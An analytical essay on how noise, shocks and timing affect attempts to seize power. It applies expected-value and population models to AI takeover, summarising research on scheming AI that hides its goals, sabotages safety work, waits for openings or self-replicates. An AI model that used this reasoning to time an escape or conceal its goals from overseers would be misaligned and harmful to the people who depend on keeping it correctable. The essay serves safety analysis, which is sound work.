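Automation could eventually make coordination among soldiers unnecessary. Soldiers who wait to see what the others do can desert a usurper as suddenly as they deserted the government, but drones with a single controller follow orders regardless of what the other drones do. A government that replaces its soldiers with drones no longer has to fear that rumours will turn its army against it. But it also loses the people who might refuse an illegal order, so whoever gains control of the drones could rule without convincing anybody.

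### Noise that helps institutions form

Until then, a usurper who wins still has to get people to follow new rules, and people who want to resist have to organise. Both need an institution that few people will join until others have. In *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025) found that noise can help such an institution get started.

In the model, people who share a resource can contribute to it, contribute and also monitor others, or do neither. In the main case, there are 20 people, and contributing lowers a person's payoff by 1. Each monitor makes five checks, and being caught also lowers a person's payoff by 1, so with m monitors someone who does not contribute expects to lose 5 × m/20. Contributing becomes the better choice only when there are more than four monitors. With fewer, people stop contributing and the institution never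 becomes established.

Anagnou and colleagues then let people misjudge the expected punishment. They multiplied each person's estimate by a random factor between a quarter and four that was equally likely to be above or below one. With these errors, the institution needed fewer supporters to get started, and it needed even fewer when the factor ranged from an eighth to eight.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the factors by which people misjudge the expected punishment are spread evenly on each side of one. With two monitors, the expected punishment is 0.5, and someone who judges it correctly will not contribute. But a third of the group overestimate it more than twofold, and they will contribute. With eight monitors, the expected punishment is 2, and the sixth of the group who underestimate it by more than half stop contributing. Noise therefore adds more contributors when the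 institution is weak than it removes when the institution is strong.

This noise seems biased, although Anagnou and colleagues call it unbiased. Factors spread in this way average about 1.56, so people on average overestimate the punishment by more than half. With the wider range, the average is about 2.5. In a separate test, the researchers made everyone overestimate the punishment by half, and this also helped the institution to form. Some of the benefit they attribute to noise may therefore come from people overestimating the punishment.

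The result also depends on the type of noise. When the noise added or subtracted random amounts instead of multiplying by them, the group became more likely to jump both from disorder to cooperation and back. The paper suggests that people would then need some way of reducing the noise once the institution exists. It also cites experiments in which people contributed less when the punishment itself, rather than their estimates of it, varied randomly.

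The model is entirely theoretical and does not specify whose institution benefits. Anagnou and colleagues note that contributing could also represent joining a protest, in which case people who misjudge the risks might rise up against a usurper when well-informed people would give up. But a usurper's new police force could benefit just as much if people overestimate how closely it is watching them.

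## When a usurper attempts, waits or tries again

A usurper makes estimates as well, and one that expects to lose may never attempt anything. Let W be the value it places on winning, F the value of trying and failing, and S the value of leaving the status quo alone. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average, which is more than S if

p > (S − F)/(W − F).

Suppose an AI values winning at 100 and failure at 0. If it values the status quo at 60, it will act only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it values the status quo at 5, it will act on a 6% chance.

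Noise can therefore protect defenders by deterring attempts, even if it causes none to fail. If noise cuts the chance of success from 70% to 50%, an AI that attacks only when its chance is at least 60% will be deterred, but one that needs only a 5% chance will still attack.

### What goes into the decision

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and a follow-up essay in 2025, Carlsmith works out what these values depend on. He considers AI systems that make plans, care about results far enough ahead to use any power they win, and choose roughly by expected value. An AI that only wants to finish some code in the next ten minutes has no use for power that takes a month to get. S depends on how satisfied the AI is with its best option other than seizing power. W is how much it values what it hopes to do with power, which Carlsmith calls ambition, minus how much it dislikes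 what it would have to do to get that power, which he calls inhibition. F depends largely on what happens to an AI that tries and fails.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Carlsmith gives no values, so suppose she rates her present life at 70, a rich life on the run at 80, and failure at 10. She would need a chance of success above 60/70, or 86%, so she doesn't steal. If she hated her job and rated her present life at 30, she would need only 29% and would steal the money. But if she rates her present life at 70 and her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 15, to 65, she would not steal even if she were certain to succeed.

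This arithmetic makes a famous scenario look odd, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that the plan loses much of its appeal if there is even a 1% risk that people shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. If the AI is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip and cares about nothing else, a takeover makes sense only if its chance of success is above 99.9%.

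Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk skip this calculation because they assume an AI that can take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure. If it is inhibited against killing, it can look for a way to take over without killing anyone. When takeover is difficult and only a few routes exist, fairly crude training against deception and violence might rule them out. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence could take over easily if progress is very fast, but thinks people may well avoid this, partly because many slightly weaker AI systems would already be at work.

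Readers of the 2024 post disagreed about S. One commenter expects AI systems to value their best peaceful option at close to zero, because their values will have almost nothing in common with ours. If S is no higher than F, an AI will take any chance of success, however much noise there is. Another commenter thinks AI systems could do well lawfully, by selling their labour and buying what they want, whereas war is wasteful and other AI systems would have reasons to fight back. This commenter adds that people's values differ too, yet violent takeovers are much rarer than we would expect if differing values were enough to cause them. History is weak evidence, though, because hardly anyone has ever had a realistic chance of taking over the world.

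Noise also affects S, which supporters of the argument tend to overlook. Suppose an AI values winning at 100, failure at 0 and the status quo (S) at 60, and has a 50% chance of success. It does nothing. Noise then increases. The AI's chance of success falls to 40%, but its future under human control also becomes less secure, so S falls to 30. The AI now attempts a takeover. Noise has raised the overall chance of a successful takeover from zero to 40%, even though it made any given attempt less likely to succeed.

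Defenders can also raise S on purpose. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering deals to AI systems that secretly have their own goals but have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In return for compensation, such an AI would reveal that its goals differ from what its developers intended and stop sabotaging their safety work. If winning is worth 100, failure is worth 0 and the chance of success is 1%, an attempt is worth 1, so any deal worth more than that is better. An AI that saw only a 50% chance that people would keep their promise would want twice as much, but Redwood Research warns that overly generous offers may be harder to believe. These deals look much less promising with an AI that has a good chance of winning and always wants more of the future.

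### Waiting for an opening

A usurper can also put off the decision until conditions improve. Suppose openings, such as a war or a breakdown in monitoring, arrive at a rate of 3% a year, while defenders find and remove a hidden usurper at a rate of 10% a year. The chance that an opening comes first is

3/(3 + 10) ≈ 23%.

If an attempt during an opening succeeds 80% of the time, waiting gives the usurper an 18% chance of winning. A usurper whose immediate attempt would succeed only 10% of the time would therefore do better to wait, unless the removal rate were above 21% a year, in which case it would do better to attack at once.

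More noise can help a patient usurper by creating openings. If turbulence doubles the rate of openings to 6% a year, the chance that one comes before the usurper is removed rises from 23% to 37.5%. But if turbulence also doubles the removal rate, perhaps because a crisis makes people replace any system they don't fully trust, the chance falls back to 23%.

A usurper that knows when it will be removed can wait for an opening and, if none arrives in time, make an attempt with a 10% chance of success. This last attempt raises its total chance of winning from 18% to 26%, so defenders do better to remove a suspected usurper without announcing a date. They can also stage false openings. If four out of five apparent openings are traps that the usurper cannot recognise, an attempt during an apparent opening succeeds 16% of the time instead of 80%, and waiting helps the usurper much less.

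Developers may remove an AI simply because a better model comes out. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, puts major releases at about one every six months. A model retired after six months has only a 1.5% chance of seeing an opening of the kind described above. In a fictional story by Redwood Research, one such model starts work in March 2028. It finds several security holes but no opportunity good enough to justify the risk of getting caught, so it never attempts a takeover. In December its developers deploy a more capable model, which also has goals of its own, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover.

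The earlier model gains from this only if the later one will do something for it. That could happen if the two happen to have similar goals, if the later model rewards the earlier one for its help, or if the earlier model secretly influences the later one's training. Redwood Research doubts all three, and points out that if the developers failed to give the first model the goals they wanted, it is unclear why that model would do better at secretly shaping the goals of the next. If each new model keeps its predecessor's goals with 80% probability, the original goals survive five replacements only 33% of the time. Developers could lower that figure by changing the training data between models.

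Frequent replacement thus makes waiting less useful to an AI, but it may also make the AI more willing to attempt a takeover with a low chance of success. If the AI cares about its own future and expects to be obsolete soon, the status quo is worth little to it.

### One newcomer after another

A status quo that lasts will face many attempts, even if most fail. Population genetics has a simple model of this, the Moran process, which the Australian statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. In a population of fixed size N, at each step one member makes a copy of itself and one random member dies. A newcomer with relative fitness r is r times as likely to reproduce as any particular resident. Its copies inherit this advantage, but the newcomer may die before making any.

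Let x be the chance that the newcomer's line dies out in a very large population. The next thing to happen to a line with one member is either a death, with probability 1/(1 + r), or a birth, with probability r/(1 + r). After a birth there are two members, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability x². So

x = 1/(1 + r) + r x²/(1 + r).

The solutions are x = 1 and x = 1/r. If r is above 1, the correct solution is x = 1/r, so the newcomer's line displaces the residents with probability 1 − 1/r. With a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), this is about 9%.

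Without chance events, a newcomer with any advantage would win every time. With them, the residents survive ten times out of eleven against an opponent who is better than they are. This is the clearest case in which noise favours the status quo. But suppose eight such newcomers arrive, each after the previous one's line has died out. The chance that at least one would displace the residents is

1 − (1/1.1)^8 ≈ 53%.

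Noise also gives weak newcomers a chance they would not otherwise have, especially in small populations. A newcomer with a 10% disadvantage displaces nine residents about 6% of the time, but it displaces 99 residents only about three times in a million.

The protection fades quickly as a newcomer's numbers grow. A type with a 10% advantage takes over in 61% of cases when it starts with ten copies, and in 99% when it starts with fifty. An AI that copied itself onto fifty machines before anyone noticed would be past the stage when bad luck is most likely to stop it.

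The analogy with politics is loose. Nobody knows what r would be for an AI, and the residents in the model don't notice newcomers, organise against them or learn from earlier ones. The model also keeps r constant, but a usurper that depends on human supporters may be at a disadvantage until it has many. Defenders would then be much safer than the formula implies, at least until something brings the usurper many supporters at once.

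### Failed attempts as warnings

titotal, who expects a failed AI rebellion to serve as a warning shot, also argues that the first AI to rebel will probably be one that has overestimated itself. Suppose 100 AI systems are secretly preparing, and each would need ten years to be ready. Their own estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The most optimistic of the hundred will typically attack after about five years, half the time it needs. With only ten AI systems, the first attack typically comes after about seven years.

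Bad luck that stops one usurper also helps to stop the next if defenders learn from the failure. If what they learn from each failure halves the next newcomer's chance, the chance that at least one of the eight newcomers in the Moran example succeeds falls from 53% to 17%.

Defenders learn only from failures they recognise, though, and they need time to respond. If AI capabilities jump very quickly, the first AI able to attack might already be able to win. A feeble attack could also make people think that AI systems are harmless, though repeated attacks would make this hard to believe. Other AI systems would also see the failed attack. If they expected a crackdown, S would fall for all of them, and some might attack at once rather than wait for defenders to find them.

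### Shocks and changes of power

Droughts give some evidence about how shocks affect governments, since neither governments nor their opponents control the rain. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011), Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone compared years of high and low rainfall within countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Dry years tended to precede moves towards democracy. They estimated that a temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. The usual explanation is that people have less to lose by protesting when the harvest has failed, and governments make concessions to calm them. The new institutions may remain after the drought ends.

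The estimate assumes that rainfall affects politics only through income, which may not be quite true. Also, a government that makes concessions has not necessarily lost to a usurper. Coups are a more direct test. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim, 2016) uses rainfall and temperature in a similar way and finds that weather-driven falls in growth make coup attempts more likely. *When to Expect a Coup d'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tests 66 possible causes of coups and finds that slow growth is among the few that hold up well. These results concern how often people attempt coups rather than how often they succeed, so they fit the idea that shocks lower the value of the status quo to potential plotters.

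Whether an assassin's shot kills or narrowly misses is also largely luck. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target, and compared what followed the successes and the failures. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. In democracies, assassinations made no clear difference to institutions, presumably because there were rules for replacing the leader. Jones and Olken also found weaker signs that failed attempts moved autocracies slightly away from democracy, as one would expect if rulers treat them as warnings.

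This evidence suggests that autocracies are especially exposed to unpredictable events, and it doesn't support a general rule that such events preserve whoever holds power. But the studies don't show that shocks help a particular usurper either. Few assassins end up in charge, and a drought is as likely to help a rival as the plotter who waited for it.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Some historical usurpers took control of large territories with very few people of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, describes three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a few ships at a time. Kokotajlo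 argues that modest advantages in technology and experience let small groups defeat much larger societies within a few years, and that an AI might do the same.

Commenters, including Matthew Barnett, put more weight on disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor several years before Pizarro's victory, and the civil war that followed between his sons had only just ended when Pizarro won. The epidemics count as noise because neither side planned or foresaw them. But they did far more harm to the defenders, because many of the Spaniards were already immune.

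Disease cannot fully explain these conquests. Cortés entered the Aztec capital and took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner before smallpox arrived. Albuquerque fought people who had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries, although he took ports rather than empires.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a handful of adventurers carried out the conquest alone. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, fought alongside Cortés. When the Aztecs drove him out of the capital in 1520 and killed a large part of his force, those allies took him in, and within a year he was besieging the city. His campaign was therefore very different from a fixed plan that fails if any one step fails. It also depended on many people who already hated the Aztecs, so an AI in a similar position would need to find comparable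 allies or manage without them.

These cases are also all successes, and a fair estimate of a conquistador's chances would have to count the failures too. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, four of whom eventually reached Mexico alive. But failed expeditions did not save the Aztecs or the Incas, because Spain could keep sending new expeditions.

### Losing control without a single winner

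Several writers describe how disorder could end human control even if no AI planned to take over. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world that has handed much of its work to AI systems, some of which seek influence and behave well only because it benefits them. Eventually, people can no longer run things without AI. Then a shock such as a war or a natural disaster causes a few automated systems to malfunction. This puts other systems in situations they were never trained for, so they malfunction too. As order breaks down, the systems that seek influence have less and less reason to behave well.

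In this scenario, the AI systems don't need to agree on a date or even communicate, because they all learn from the shock at the same time that the rules have changed. Noise replaces the plan that a usurper would otherwise need. The result resembles a bank run, except that reassurance cannot restore the old arrangement. The scenario depends on so much automation that people cannot recover by hand, and on many systems having similar hidden motives. Christiano could not test either condition.

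Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, once thought Christiano's account was the most likely way for AI to go wrong. His *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes a messier scenario. Companies learn to control AI well enough to make it a major strategic advantage, but not well enough to control the superintelligence that follows within six months to three years. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so none wants to slow down. The risks of war, misuse, a company or country seizing power, and rogue AI all rise at once. Everyone behaves understandably given the pressure, but one of these dangers still ends in irreversible catastrophe.

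Hobbhahn gives no probabilities and offers this as his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole. But even if the details are wrong, the scenario's structure matters because turbulence that ruins a rogue AI's plans may also make war or misuse more likely.

EleutherAI has tried to turn a story of this kind into equations. Its model divides the work AI does to build new AI systems into cooperative work and uncooperative work, which tends to make later systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, but cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AI systems find and fix some of the uncooperative work.

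A stripped-down version shows how leakage adds up. Suppose 10% of what cooperative AI builds turns out to be uncooperative, everything that uncooperative AI builds is uncooperative, and people catch and fix a quarter of all the uncooperative work. If q is the uncooperative share, it settles where

q = 0.75 × (0.1 × (1 − q) + q),

which gives 23%. If people fixed half of the uncooperative work instead of a quarter, the share would settle at 9%. The accidents all push in the same direction, because a careless mistake can make an AI system less cooperative but is unlikely to make it more so.

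In EleutherAI's full model, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25% in the central case. It passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as high risk, about 1.4 years after AI systems begin to contribute more than people to AI development. There is no single moment at which people hand over control. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes almost all of today's uncooperative behaviour to leakage and predicts that the problem will grow if uncooperative AI becomes able to spread without human help.

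The forecast depends heavily on its inputs. Halving the leakage would bring the final share just under 10%. According to *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post by the model's author, an increase of only 3–4% in how effectively uncooperative work reproduces itself would lead to a complete takeover. The author puts little weight on the results as predictions because the evidence for the most important numbers is poor. The forecast also treats all present misbehaviour as if it could spread by itself, which probably makes it too pessimistic.

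Adding noise would probably push the forecast in the opposite direction. EleutherAI warns that the risk can be much higher if uncooperative traits vary in how well they spread. Suppose half of the uncooperative work shrinks by 10% per generation and the other half grows by 10%. The average growth rate is zero, but after twenty generations the total has grown to 3.4 times its starting amount, and nearly all of it descends from the growing half. Selection favors the variants that happen to spread well, much as it does in the Moran process.

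The companion post also discusses "patient defectors", AI systems that behave well nearly all the time while they wait for a rare chance to gain power unobserved. Its author thinks they would find it hard to protect themselves as long as they are few. An AI that can sabotage only one piece of research in fifty will struggle to stop people from discovering how to detect it. This is plausible for a discovery that many teams could make, but much less so if the discovery depends on one experiment.

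### An adversary that keeps things fragile

A hostile actor might even work to maintain the status quo for a while. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an adversary who gains from the gap between what a society could achieve by cooperating and what it does achieve. The adversary can cause a collapse only once, and the loss is larger if the society has more to lose.

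Suppose two people each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that person gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each also cares about the other's payoff, w times as much as about their own. Someone who expects the other to cooperate will do the same if 4 + 4w is at least 5, which means w is at least 1/4. Someone who expects the other to defect will also defect if 2 + 2w is at least 5w, which means w is at most 2/3. Between these values, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable, and Hirota calls this range the fragile cooperation band. People in it cooperate but would stop if they lost confidence in each other. The adversary can influence w, so it can try to keep people in this range.

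If cooperation collapsed now, the pair would lose 4 in total. If cooperation becomes more productive and each would get 4.4 next year, they would lose 4.8 in a collapse then. An adversary who values next year's results at 95% of this year's would count that loss as 4.56. It should therefore wait, and be willing to give up as much as 0.56 to keep the pair in the fragile range, provided they would otherwise leave it. A society could thus look stable and increasingly prosperous partly because an adversary is waiting until a collapse would do more damage.

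Random shocks make this adversary less willing to wait. If there is a 20% chance that an accident causes the collapse first and leaves the adversary with nothing, waiting until next year is worth only about 3.65 to it, so it should strike now.

The model is purely theoretical, and Hirota presents the adversary as an ideal type, not a description of a particular actor. This adversary wants to cause a loss rather than take control, so it is not strictly a usurper. A usurper might still have a similar reason to wait, since power stations and chip factories that need fewer human workers are worth more to an AI that plans to take them over. It would be hard to tell such an actor from an ordinary one, because a company that profits from a badly run system may also spend money to keep it as it is. Hirota accepts that the motive cannot be inferred from the system's survival.
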